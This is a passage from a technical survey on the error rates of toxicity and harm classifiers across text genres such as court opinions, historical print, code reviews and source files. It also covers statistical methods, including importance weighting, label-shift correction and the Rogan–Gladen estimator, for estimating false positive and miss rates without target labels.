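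Whole stories are easier to label, because the author's own warning can serve as the label. In *Trigger Warnings* (2022), Wolska, Schröder and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which stories carried a violence warning, with F1 scores between 0.585 and 0.798. Those classifiers were trained on fan fiction, and one trained on comments would probably do worse. A larger collection, described in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), covers 36 kinds of warning and includes 42,084 works marked for violence and 18,708 for abusive language.

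Authors' warnings about abusive language are better suited to measuring misses than false positives. A work with a warning presumably contains such language, but a work without one may contain it too. The warnings also apply to whole works, some as long as books, and don't show which passages prompted them.

### Historical print

Old books and newspapers often describe violence too, and they contain unfamiliar language and scanning errors. Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, consists mostly of 18th- and 19th-century material. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran an off-the-shelf classifier built for modern web text on a sample of it and examined the highest-scoring passages. Many were not toxic by the researchers' own standard, which gives the lowest score to text that mentions violence objectively.

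One passage that scored 0.99 resembles a newspaper crime report. After a week of drinking, a man comes to his mother's door with a razor, cuts his own throat without killing himself, and then attacks her. The passage quotes his threat to kill her, as a court opinion might, but the classifier scored it as if the writer were making the threat.

A passage from Deuteronomy about which meat the Israelites may eat and how they should tithe their corn, wine and oil also scored 0.99. Arnett and colleagues suspect that its archaic language raised the score, though single words such as "dieth" and "alien" could also be the cause. Archaic language is also the most likely reason that *Dred Scott* scored so low, so if they are right, old prose can push scores in either direction. A builder therefore can't correct for a text's age by only raising or only lowering the threshold.

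A French passage that records the inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. Its language, its heavy use of capitals or its many characters garbled in scanning could have raised the score. Rescoring it in lower case, then with the characters repaired, then in English translation would separate these causes. The researchers noticed that text with many capital letters tended to score higher, and they cite earlier work in which scanning errors made toxicity classification less accurate.

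Scanning can also create false positives by merging unrelated text. One high-scoring passage runs together advice on disciplining workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the census, presumably because they were printed next to each other. Arnett and colleagues attribute the score to the phrase "fear, hate and strike" in the advice and the word "army" in the notice, though the notice only compares the number of census takers to the size of the army. Word lists produce similar false positives. In one set of old newspapers, every use of "bitch" the researchers found referred to a female dog or other animal.

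These examples come from the top of the ranking, and almost any classifier will produce some absurd high scores if it runs over enough text. They don't give a false positive rate, and they can't show what the classifier missed. It probably misses prejudice written in the polite prose of its day and slurs made unrecognisable by scanning errors, much as online filters miss deliberate misspellings. Arnett and colleagues responded by training their own classifier, Celadon, on labels from a language model.

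### Developers' talk

Software repositories contain two genres that a builder needs to keep apart: source code, and developers' conversations about it in code reviews, issue threads and chat channels. The conversations have much better labels.

Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, labelled 6,533 code review comments from three open-source projects and 4,140 messages from Gitter, a chat service for developers. Two of the researchers judged every text by a written rubric, under which insults, threats, flirtation and any profanity were toxic, but calling oneself or one's own work stupid was not. About 20% of the code review comments and 35% of the Gitter messages were toxic by this standard.

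The paper reports the precision and recall of five classifiers on these texts and on 3,000 Jigsaw comments. The rates below follow from those figures and the counts of toxic and harmless texts. DPCNN is a neural network trained on Jigsaw comments.

| Text | Perspective, false positive rate | Perspective, miss rate | DPCNN, false positive rate | DPCNN, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 15% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
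| Gitter messages | 18% | 19% | 3% | 49% |
| Code reviews | 29% | 24% | 3% | 72% |

Perspective's false positive rate and miss rate both rose as the text became more formal. DPCNN's false positive rate fell slightly, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the toxic code review comments. A BERT-based classifier trained on the same Jigsaw data performed similarly on code reviews, with a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 75%. For these two classifiers, misses were a far larger problem than false positives, although the field pays most attention to harmless technical words being flagged. Most of the tools reliably caught swearing, which was more common in the toxic Gitter messages than in the toxic code reviews.

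All of these rates describe the researchers' sample, which differs greatly from the full stream of comments. To find enough toxic texts, they took every comment that Perspective scored above 0.5, then an equal number from each of five score bands below that. Only 3,213 of about 1.34 million code review comments scored above 0.5, so Perspective's false positive rate on the full stream can't have been higher than about 0.24%, compared with 29% in the sample.

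The miss rate probably changes in the opposite direction. If one in 1,000 of the remaining comments were toxic, Perspective would have missed about 1,340 toxic comments, more than the roughly 1,000 it caught. The published precision and recall imply that Perspective flagged about 2,500 of the sampled code review comments, not 3,213. An unannounced update between sampling and testing, of the kind Hartmann and colleagues describe, would explain the difference.

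Most of the tools wrongly flagged sentences in which developers wrote about killing processes, dumping data, dead code, dirty files or naked pointers. Some tools treated capitalised names from program code, such as "DCHECK", as shouting. Most of the tools also flagged developers who asked "maybe a stupid question", although the rubric exempts such remarks. Snippets of code inside comments caused several other errors, and Sarker and colleagues recommend removing code before scoring.

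One of the five tools, STRUDEL, tries to correct for technical words by replacing them with neutral ones before it measures a comment's politeness. But it also takes Perspective's score for the original text as an input, and its false positive rate on code reviews was 41%, even higher than Perspective's. The replacement would also hide an insult when a reviewer uses a technical word as one, for example by calling a colleague's change "garbage".

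Retraining the classifiers on developers' text worked better. DPCNN's F1 on held-out code reviews rose from 0.41 to 0.88, and its miss rate fell from 72% to 11%. The BERT-based classifier's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.73. The F1 gains on Gitter messages were smaller, from 0.65 to 0.74 for DPCNN and from 0.66 to 0.86 for the BERT-based classifier.

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) later built on this by marking the exact words that made 3,757 of 19,651 code review comments toxic. A model trained on these labels found toxic words with an F1 of 0.88. A larger dataset isn't necessarily more useful, however. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of the field, lists a set of 1.13 million developer comments labeled using Perspective and pattern matching. Because the labels came partly from Perspective, a builder can't use them to measure Perspective's errors.

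*The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) gives the most complete error estimate for a natural stream of text. ToxiCR, a classifier trained on the 19,651 code review comments, flagged 0.74% of 101.5 million comments on proposed code changes. The researchers labelled a random 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 toxic, a precision of 89%. The other 11% of flags correspond to a false positive rate of about 0.085%. The miss rate of 13% is less certain because the researchers measured recall on a different dataset.

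A classifier trained on developers' comments can still misjudge other comments by developers. Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, trained a classifier called ToxiShield on 38,761 comments from the code-sharing site GitHub and reached an F1 of 0.97 on held-out comments. The classifier still mistook some technical terms for profanity and labeled some mockery as harmless. Another part of their system treated a comment as toxic because it proposed a variable name containing the word "disgusting".

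Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, trained ToxiShield with its developers' code and data and ran it on 5,000 labelled GitHub conversations, where its F1 was 0.148. About 4% of this sample was toxic, compared with 26% of ToxiShield's own data, but that difference alone would have lowered the F1 only to about 0.90. The published GitHub scores imply that ToxiShield wrongly flagged around 14% of non-toxic conversations and missed around 65% of toxic ones, even though the sample left out the conversations most likely to be confusing.

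The new dataset contained whole conversations instead of single comments. Rahman and colleagues report that ToxiShield often flagged isolated frustration regardless of the surrounding discussion. Their definition of toxicity also covers dismissive and mocking language, so differences in labeling may explain part of the gap.

Nemotron-3-Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters, made the opposite kind of error. On 898 labelled conversations, it flagged none of the 696 harmless ones but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute the misses to implicit hostility that depends on context. Toxic comments on GitHub are often condescending or dismissive without containing any abusive words.

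The same study shows how easy it is to misread a miss rate when harm is rare. A smaller language model labelled 124,757 conversations, and people reviewed the labels most likely to be wrong. After this review, 946 conversations (0.76%) were marked as toxic. The researchers then checked 4,800 of the conversations that had passed as harmless without review and found four toxic ones. They call this a false negative rate of 0.083%, but that figure is the share of passed conversations that are toxic. Across the roughly 122,000 conversations that passed this way, about 100 toxic ones would have been missed (the confidence interval runs from about 30 to 260), or around a tenth of all the toxic conversations.

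### Source files

Source files contain many of the same technical words and capitalised names, so they are likely to cause some of the same false positives. They can also mention offensive words without using them to offend. For example, the source code of a swear-word filter has to list swear words. False negatives are harder to predict from a classifier's errors on conversations, at least if the builder's definition of harm covers malicious programs.

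Ransomware encrypts someone's files and demands payment for the key. Its main loop opens each file, encrypts the contents and deletes the original. A legitimate encryption tool may do the same, with the same library functions and variable names. The harm comes from running the program on someone else's computer without permission, and the file need not contain any rude language. The Jigsaw labels cover insults, threats and obscenity, so a classifier trained on them has no basis for scoring the two programs differently. The classifier might flag a threatening ransom note stored in the file, but the attacker can keep the note elsewhere.

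If a classifier's flags were unrelated to what a program does, it would flag malicious files as often as any others. On The Stack that rate was about 1%, so it would miss about 99% of malicious files. Its overall flag rate would be the same whether malicious files made up a millionth of the corpus or a tenth, so a low flag rate on code is not evidence that little harm got through. If the definition of harm covers only abusive language, malicious programs don't count as misses, and the builder needs a separate tool to find them.

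### Causes of error by genre

The table lists the most likely causes of error in each genre. Several entries on misses are inferences from how the classifiers work, because few labelled studies include harmful text that the classifiers failed to flag.

| Genre | Main cause of false positives | Main cause of misses | Labelled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | Quoted threats, slurs and racist laws | Prejudice in formal or archaic prose | None found for opinions, some for legal questions put to chatbots |
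| Scientific papers | Medical and linguistic vocabulary, made worse by length under the any-sentence rule | Harmful content in technical language without abuse | None found for papers, some for peer reviews and medical questions |
| Fiction | Characters' abuse and described violence, if the definition exempts depictions | Disturbing scenes written in ordinary words | Yes, for film dialogue and fan fiction |
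| Historical print | Reports of violence, archaic words, capitals, scanning errors and foreign text | Prejudice in polite old prose, and slurs garbled in scanning | Hand-picked examples without error rates |
| Code | Technical words, capitalised names and code snippets | Condescension and mockery in developers' talk, and what the program does in source files | Yes for developers' talk, but those labels don't cover source files |

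## Can labelled comments be reweighted to stand in for another genre?

A builder with no labels for court opinions or scientific papers usually still has labelled comments and a great deal of unlabelled text from the target genre. Reweighting is an old way to combine the two. A pollster whose sample has too few young people counts each young respondent more heavily. Similarly, a builder could give more weight to the comments that most resemble scientific papers, then estimate the error rates from the weighted comments.

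Reweighting labelled comments to stand in for papers works only if the labels carry over to papers in some way. We first consider how much we can learn from unlabelled text without such an assumption, and then look at the weights.

### What unlabelled text can establish

Labelled comments can stand in for another genre only to a very limited extent. Suppose a builder knows exactly how common every possible comment is, how likely each one is to be harmful, and how common every text is in the target genre. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target genre is then identifiable (the data fit only one value) if and only if this knowledge and the builder's assumptions together fix the chance of harm for each target text (Proposition 1). Collecting more unlabelled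 text doesn't help, because the builder already knows how common every target text is.

For the first half of the proof, if what the builder knows fixes the chance of harm for every text, averaging over the target texts gives the classifier's accuracy. For the other half, suppose that two versions of the target genre, A and B, both fit everything the builder knows but differ in the chance of harm for some texts. Among those texts, take a classifier that passes the ones that are more likely to be harmful in A and flags the ones that are more likely to be harmful in B. It makes more mistakes if A is the true version than if B is. The builder has the same data in both cases, so can't tell from them which error rate is right.

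The same paper gives an example in which each text has a single score, *x*, that is higher for more abusive-sounding text. The scores of harmless comments follow a bell curve, and those of harmful comments follow a second bell curve centred at a higher score. The target genre has the same two curves, but the proportions of harmless and harmful texts are different.

In an invented example, the two humps are centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the comments belong to each hump, and the classifier flags anything above 1. In the target genre, 90% of texts belong to the lower hump.

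| Assumption | Flag rate | Prevalence | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 22.7% | 10% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Covariate shift | 22.7% | 28% | 7.3% | 37.8% |

Under label shift, the lower hump is still the harmless one, so 10% of texts are harmful and the classifier's two error rates don't change. Under covariate shift, a text at any given *x* is as likely to be harmful as a comment at that *x*. Half the comments at *x* = 1 were harmful, so half the texts at *x* = 1 in the new genre are too, even though the lower hump is now nine times as large as the upper one. Both rows fit the data perfectly, but one has more than double the miss rate of the other.

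(The overall share of mistakes happens to be 15.9% in both rows, because the change in false positives exactly cancels the change in misses. Garg and colleagues write that the two overall errors differ for every classifier in this set-up, but their derivation has a sign slip, and this classifier is a counterexample. The proposition itself is unaffected.)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no procedure using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibrated scores on the target. For some pair of targets that look identical without labels, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on at least one of them.

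### Weighting comments under covariate shift

Suppose the builder accepts covariate shift, so that a given text is equally likely to be harmful in a comment thread and in a paper. Write *p*ₛ(*x*) for how common text *x* is among comments and *p*ₜ(*x*) for how common it is among papers. The importance weight is the ratio

*w*(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) ÷ *p*ₛ(*x*)

Let flag(*x*) be 1 if the classifier flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. The share of papers that are both harmless and flagged is then

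Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) · P(harmless | *x*) · flag(*x*) = Σ *p*ₛ(*x*) · *w*(*x*) · P(harmless | *x*) · flag(*x*)

The left side is an average over papers, which have no labels. The right side is a weighted average over comments, which do. The two sides are equal if P(harmless | *x*) is the same in both genres and if every text that occurs among papers also occurs among comments, since otherwise the weight would involve dividing by zero. The same step works for misses, and it leads to these estimates:

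false positive rate = total weight of flagged harmless comments ÷ total weight of all harmless comments

miss rate = total weight of unflagged harmful comments ÷ total weight of all harmful comments

If every weight is 1, these give the running example's original rates of 450 ÷ 9,000 and 200 ÷ 1,000.

Almost every text in a corpus occurs only once, so nobody can measure *p*ₛ or *p*ₜ by counting. Fortunately the weights need only the ratio, and a model that tells the two genres apart can supply it. The builder mixes comments with papers and trains the model to estimate *c*(*x*), the probability that text *x* is a paper. If papers make up a share ρ of the mixture, Bayes' rule gives

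*w*(*x*) = ((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ) · *c*(*x*) ÷ (1 − *c*(*x*))

With equal numbers of comments and papers, a comment with a 0.5 probability of being a paper gets a weight of 1, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 9. The model needs no harm labels, only genre labels, which require no annotation. But its probabilities have to be accurate near 1, where small differences change the weight greatly. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives 999, and few models can reliably distinguish the two.

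### How many labels are left

Large weights on a few comments make the estimate depend on those few. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² ÷ Σ *w*²

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 labelled comments read a bit like academic prose and get a weight of 400 each, while the other 9,980 get 0.2. The weights add up to 9,996 and their squares to about 3.2 million, so the effective sample size is about 31. The 10,000 labels therefore give an estimate about as precise as one from 31 equally weighted labels.

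The estimated miss rate is even less reliable, because it depends only on harmful comments. If two of the 20 heavily weighted comments are harmful, the estimate is 4% when the classifier caught both, 44% when it caught one and 84% when it caught neither.

Labelling more comments of the same kind increases the effective sample size slowly. At this rate, it would take about 320,000 comments to reach 1,000 effective labels. It may help even less if the expected squared weight is infinite, because the effective sample size depends on that quantity. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that a classifier trained with importance weights converges only if the expected squared weight is finite.

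Many people clip the weights, replacing any weight above some cap with the cap. A cap of 20 would raise the effective sample size in this example from 31 to about 680. It would also cut the 20 paper-like comments' share of the total weight from 80% to 17%, so the estimate would mostly describe ordinary comments again.

### Do comments overlap with other genres?

Whether real weights look like this depends on overlap, or how often texts typical of the target genre also appear in the source genre. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, studied overlap in medical and social research between people who received a treatment and people who didn't. Applied to genres, their "strict overlap" condition requires that any given text have at least some constant probability η of belonging to each genre. They prove that under this condition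 no model can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η.

In reverse, this gives an easy test. If a model can tell comments from papers 99% of the time in an even mixture, η can't be more than 1%, and some texts must have weights of about 99 or more, or about 1/99 or less. D'Amour and colleagues note that the condition is one-sided when only one group is the target, so the very small weights are harmless here. They only remove comments that resemble no paper from the estimate. The difficulty is with papers that resemble no comment, since no labelled text can represent them.

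The test gives a poor result for fiction. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, compared 9,948 fan fiction stories with 2,643 stories from Reddit forums where people recount true events, such as their scariest experiences. They sorted words into about 40 broad categories of meaning, such as body parts or verbs of perception, and calculated how often each category occurred in each document. Using only those frequencies, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) separated the two kinds of story with an F1 of 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests the model only on documents it wasn't trained on.

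That F1 means the genre classifier made at most about 40 mistakes on the 12,591 documents. It therefore classified nearly all the fan fiction correctly and mistook at most about 40 of the Reddit stories, or 1.5%, for fan fiction. If the same held for 10,000 labelled comments, fewer than about 150 would get almost all the weight in the reweighted sample, and at a prevalence of 10% only about 15 of those would be harmful.

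The study is limited as evidence about harm classifiers because it covers only English, has no harm labels, and its fan fiction stories are all between 2,000 and 10,000 words long. Ordinary comments probably overlap with fiction even less than these Reddit posts do, since the posts are at least stories. But shorter passages are harder to tell apart. When Piper and Zhou trained BERT on passages from recent fiction and non-fiction books, it reached an F1 of 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five sentences. A filter that scores single sentences, as Dolma's does, therefore has a better chance of finding comments that match fiction, though a single sentence often leaves out the context that would show it is a quotation.

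Other genres in mixed corpora seem just as easy to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which of six sources a text came from, with 98.25% accuracy. The sources were two web corpora, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. None of these is a comment collection, but comments are probably not much harder to identify.

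Their model could even tell apart C4 and FineWeb, two corpora of ordinary web pages, with about 88% accuracy, while two machine learning researchers managed 63%. Stripping out line breaks, lists and other formatting cut the model's accuracy to 72%. Corpora therefore differ partly in layout, which presumably has little to do with harm but still pushes the weights towards extremes.

Effective sample size can be high even when the source and target don't overlap at all. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether answers are correct, and tried to transfer a calibration from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics questions to summaries. They built the weights from the words in the questions. Their weighting code worked on shifts they had constructed, where they knew the right answer. On the real tasks, the model used to distinguish source from target typically separated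 them perfectly, yet the effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24.

This probably happened because every source text looked almost equally unlike the target. They all got similar tiny weights, which became nearly uniform when rescaled to average 1. The weighting therefore had almost no effect, and the standard check did not flag a problem. A builder can detect this by checking whether the weighted comments reproduce known facts about the target genre. In the running example, the classifier flags 9.5% of scientific documents, so it should also flag 9.5% of the comments after weighting. A different rate means the weights are wrong, but even if the rates match, the comments' labels may not be valid for scientific documents.

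### Weighting on the flag alone

A builder can avoid extreme weights by comparing the genres on fewer features. The simplest comparison uses only one feature, whether the classifier flagged the text. In the running example, the classifier flags 12.5% of comments and 9.5% of scientific documents, so each flagged comment gets a weight of 9.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.76 and each unflagged comment gets a weight of 90.5 ÷ 87.5 ≈ 1.034.

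| | Comments | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 800 | 0.76 | 608 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 200 | 1.034 | 207 |
| Harmless, flagged | 450 | 0.76 | 342 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 8,550 | 1.034 | 8,843 |

The estimated prevalence for science is 815 ÷ 10,000, or 8.1%. The false positive rate is 342 ÷ 9,185, or 3.7%, and the miss rate is 207 ÷ 815, or 25%. The effective sample size is above 9,900, so reweighting loses hardly any precision.

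The estimates depend on a much stronger assumption, though. Weighting on the flag requires that 64% of flagged papers and 2.3% of unflagged papers are harmful, the same rates as for comments. If the 95,000 flagged documents are harmless papers on anatomy and criminal law, the false positive rate is at least 9.5%, more than double the estimate. Whatever the papers contain, this method can't produce a prevalence below 2.3% or above 64%. For the code collection, which has a flag rate of 1.2%, it gives a prevalence of 3% and a miss rate of 75%. The miss rate is high almost entirely because the method assumes that 2.3% of unflagged files are harmful.

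Reweighting can go wrong even if covariate shift holds exactly for whole texts, meaning that a given text has the same chance of being harmful in either genre. Flagged comments are mostly insults, while flagged papers may mostly be clinical descriptions, so the two flagged groups can have very different rates of harm.

### Weighting on slices

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reweights labelled comments using "slicing functions", which are simple yes-or-no tests of a text that the user writes. The method weights the comments so that their mix of answers matches the target genre's. For a harm classifier, a builder might test whether a text contains a quotation, a medical term or the name of a minority group. Irrelevant differences such as layout don't affect the weights, because no slicing function tests for them.

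Their error bound has three parts. The first is bias from relevant differences that the slices leave out, and the second is bias from slicing functions that give wrong answers. More labels reduce neither bias, but they do reduce the third part, random error, which grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

The test closest to harm filtering used CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels. Chen and colleagues changed how often the test comments mentioned eight identity groups, then estimated a BERT classifier's accuracy on them. The unadjusted accuracy was off by 1.62 percentage points. Weighting on the eight groups reduced the error to 0.12 points, and plain weighting, which used a model trained to distinguish the two sets, reduced it to 0.03. This was an easy case because both sets came from one collection and the researchers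 created the shift by resampling, so covariate shift and overlap held by design.

In a harder test, the labelled examples came from one genre and the target text from several. Classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers defined the slices using only each classifier's predictions and uncertainty. Across eight classifiers, the average error in predicted accuracy was 6.2 points with no adjustment, 5.5 with plain weighting and 3.6 with slices. When the researchers merged two of the three answers into one, plain weighting did worse than no adjustment (3.7 points against 3.0), while slices reduced the error to 1.6.

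The choice of slices can matter more than anything else. In a test on sentence pairs chosen to share many words, one slice for shared words left an error of 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced it to 5.9, and adding the plain weights as another slice reduced it to 0.6. To make this possible, the researchers had moved 1% of the target data into the source. They could also check the true accuracy after each change, which a builder without target labels can't do.

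Weighting on the score alone has done worse on comments. Garg and colleagues tried it as a baseline for their own method, average thresholded confidence, which predicts accuracy from the share of texts above a confidence cut-off. On CivilComments, weighting on the classifier's confidence was off by 12.6 points on average, or 10.8 after they recalibrated the scores. On Amazon reviews it was off by only about 2.4. The two CivilComments results aren't directly comparable because the target sets differed, but they fit the explanation that weighting works when the features include whatever changed. A classifier's confidence may not reflect which group a comment mentions.

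All of these tests predicted accuracy, which combines false positives and false negatives. An error of 3.6 points in predicted accuracy might be tolerable for choosing between models, but an error that large would make an estimated false positive rate of around 5% almost meaningless.

### Estimators with guarantees

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give estimators for the false positive rate and recall under covariate shift. To estimate these rates for the unlabelled texts, they weight each labelled text by the odds that a text like it went unlabelled, which equal the earlier ratio up to a constant. They then add a correction from a second model's predictions (prediction-powered inference). In large samples, the estimates centre on the true rates and are at least as precise as those from weighting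 alone.

The guarantee requires that labelled and unlabelled texts with the same features have the same chance of being harmful, and that every kind of text had some chance of being labelled and some chance of being left unlabelled. The main results also require the chances of being labelled to be known. One of the paper's examples is a social media company that labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. The method would suit the company well if it chose accounts at random with known probabilities, which could be higher for large accounts. But no scientific paper had any chance of entering a set of labelled comments, so the second condition fails when the genre changes. The demonstrations use simulated data and a dataset on wine quality.

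*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) relaxes a different condition by allowing the weights to grow without limit, because the usual conditions on them often fail in practice. This helps where matching comments are rare, but the weight is undefined where there are none. Rich features also make the weights harder to estimate. In *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024), models trained with importance weights became less accurate on the target as the number of features grew, and some did worse than models trained without weights.

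Other guarantees replace the covariate shift assumption with another that the builder can't check. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the prevalence and a few features to change together, but a move from comments to court opinions changes many features. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) gives only an upper limit on the overall error. Its method searches for a second classifier that agrees with the original on source texts but disagrees with it as much as possible on target texts. The limit is the original's error on source texts plus the gap between the two disagreement rates. It holds provided that the true labels wouldn't produce a larger gap than the second classifier does, and the "almost" in the title refers to this condition.

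No one appears to have published a test that reweights a harm classifier's training comments to resemble papers, opinions, novels or code, and then compares the result with human labels from the new genre.

### Why concept shift defeats every version

Every estimator above that weights comments uses the labels people gave those comments. The weights change how much each label counts, but not the label itself. Under concept shift, the weighted estimate therefore includes labels that are wrong for the other genre.

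Improving the weights can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a few labelled comments contain "Kill the parent and all its children", annotators marked them as threats, and the harm classifier flagged them. A model that distinguishes comments from source code will score these among the most code-like comments, so they get some of the largest weights. The estimate for source code then counts their flags as correct detections, although flags on the same text in real source files would be false positives.

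Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured an effect of this kind on customer records rather than text. Their classifier predicted which users of a music service would cancel. In one test, they changed only the mix of users, by including more who rarely listened. Importance weighting predicted the classifier's F1 to within 0.01, whereas assuming that F1 had not changed gave an error of 0.12.

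In a second test, they set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, as a database fault might. Many users who now looked inactive were in fact listening as usual, so the same record no longer implied the same risk of cancelling. Weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. With both changes at once, the errors were 0.11 and 0.06. A threat quoted in a court opinion poses a similar problem because its words misleadingly match those of a comment that was a real threat.

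Leest and colleagues also tried optimal transport, which makes the opposite assumption, that the recorded features can change while the outcomes stay fixed. It did well on the database fault (an error of 0.05) and very badly on the change of users (0.41). Each method was accurate only when its assumption held, as expected from the identifiability result.

A builder might try to turn concept shift back into covariate shift by describing each text more fully. For example, the features could include the sentence before a threat. If that sentence is "The defendant then sent a second message", the threat is being presented as evidence, and it is presumably no more harmful in a comment than in a court opinion. But hardly any comments introduce a threat that way, so the overlap between the genres disappears. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tension in medical research, where measuring more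 about each patient makes comparisons between two groups fairer but also makes the groups easier to tell apart.

When some texts occur in only one of the two genres, even the size of the concept shift is unclear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure is ill-defined in this case and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from data. A sentence that appears only in court opinions has no comment label to compare with, so someone has to read the opinion to label the sentence.

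## What if only the share of harmful text differs?

Under label shift, harmful texts look alike in both genres, and so do harmless texts. The classifier therefore has the same recall and the same false positive rate in each genre. A builder who assumes label shift can measure both rates on labelled comments, without having to find comments that resemble papers. Prevalence is then the only unknown in the identity for the flag rate.

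### From the flag rate to prevalence

With recall written for one minus the miss rate, subtracting the false positive rate from both sides of that identity gives

flag rate − false positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

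In the running example, the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% on comments, and it flags 9.5% of one million scientific documents. The estimated prevalence is (0.095 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.0%, which is 60,000 harmful documents. The classifier flags 48,000 of these, along with 5% of the 940,000 harmless documents, or 47,000. Precision is therefore 48,000 ÷ 95,000, or about 51%, compared with 64% on comments.

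The formula works reasonably well when its assumption holds. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers to recognise positive Amazon reviews, then resampled the test reviews so that only the share of positive ones changed. When that share differed from the share in the training data by 50 percentage points, the raw flag rate was off by about 17 points on average and the corrected estimate by about 9. Many of the worst errors occurred when recall was barely higher than the false positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them, and a small difference magnifies any mistake in either.

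### The error rates are an input

With 10,000 labelled comments, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence in science runs from about 5.4% to 6.6%. This narrow interval accounts only for random variation in which comments were sampled. The builder wanted to know whether the classifier behaves differently on papers, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility. All three situations below would produce a flag rate of 9.5%.

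| Situation in the scientific documents | Prevalence | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds | 6% | 5% | 20% | 51% |
| Every document is harmless | 0% | 9.5% | Undefined | 0% |
| Much of the harm is in technical language | 20% | 1.9% | 60% | 84% |

The formula gives a prevalence of 6.0% and a precision of 51% in every row. The label shift assumption sets the false positive rate and the miss rate in every genre to their values for comments. A builder can use it to estimate prevalence and precision, but not to find out whether the classifier makes more errors in another genre.

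### The confusion-matrix form

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write the estimate as a set of linear equations, which makes this limitation easy to see. Let *w*₁ be the prevalence of harmful text in the target genre divided by its prevalence in the source genre, and let *w*₀ be the same ratio for harmless text. For the scientific documents, the equations are

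0.080 *w*₁ + 0.045 *w*₀ = 0.095

0.020 *w*₁ + 0.855 *w*₀ = 0.905

The four numbers on the left form the confusion matrix, which gives the shares of comments that are harmful and flagged (800 of 10,000), harmless and flagged (450), harmful and passed (200), and harmless and passed (8,550). The numbers on the right are the shares of scientific documents that the classifier flags and passes. The solution is *w*₁ = 0.6 and *w*₀ ≈ 1.044, so prevalence falls from 10% to 6%, as before.

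These ratios are importance weights that depend on a comment's label, not its text. All harmful comments get the same weight, as do all harmless ones, so neither error rate changes, whatever the values of *w*₁ and *w*₀. For example, weighting each harmful comment by 0.6 turns the 800 caught and 200 missed into 480 and 120, so the miss rate is still 20%. The false positive rate likewise stays at 5%.

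The matrix form is useful when there are more than two categories, such as threats, slurs, sexual content and harmless text. It requires label shift, that every category in the target genre also occurs in the source genre, and that the matrix is invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. With two categories, the matrix is invertible unless recall equals the false positive rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as both samples grow, and that they are less accurate when the matrix is nearly non-invertible. They tested the method on images with simulated label shift.

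### Expectation-maximisation

Both versions above reduce each score to flagged or not flagged. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the scores themselves, which must be calibrated on the source genre. Its method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing missing labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them.

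It starts with the prevalence among comments, π₀, as its first guess π for the prevalence among papers. It then repeats two steps until π stops changing:

1. Adjust every paper's score *s* to the current guess, using Bayes' rule:

   adjusted score = *s* · (π ÷ π₀) ÷ [*s* · (π ÷ π₀) + (1 − *s*) · (1 − π) ÷ (1 − π₀)]
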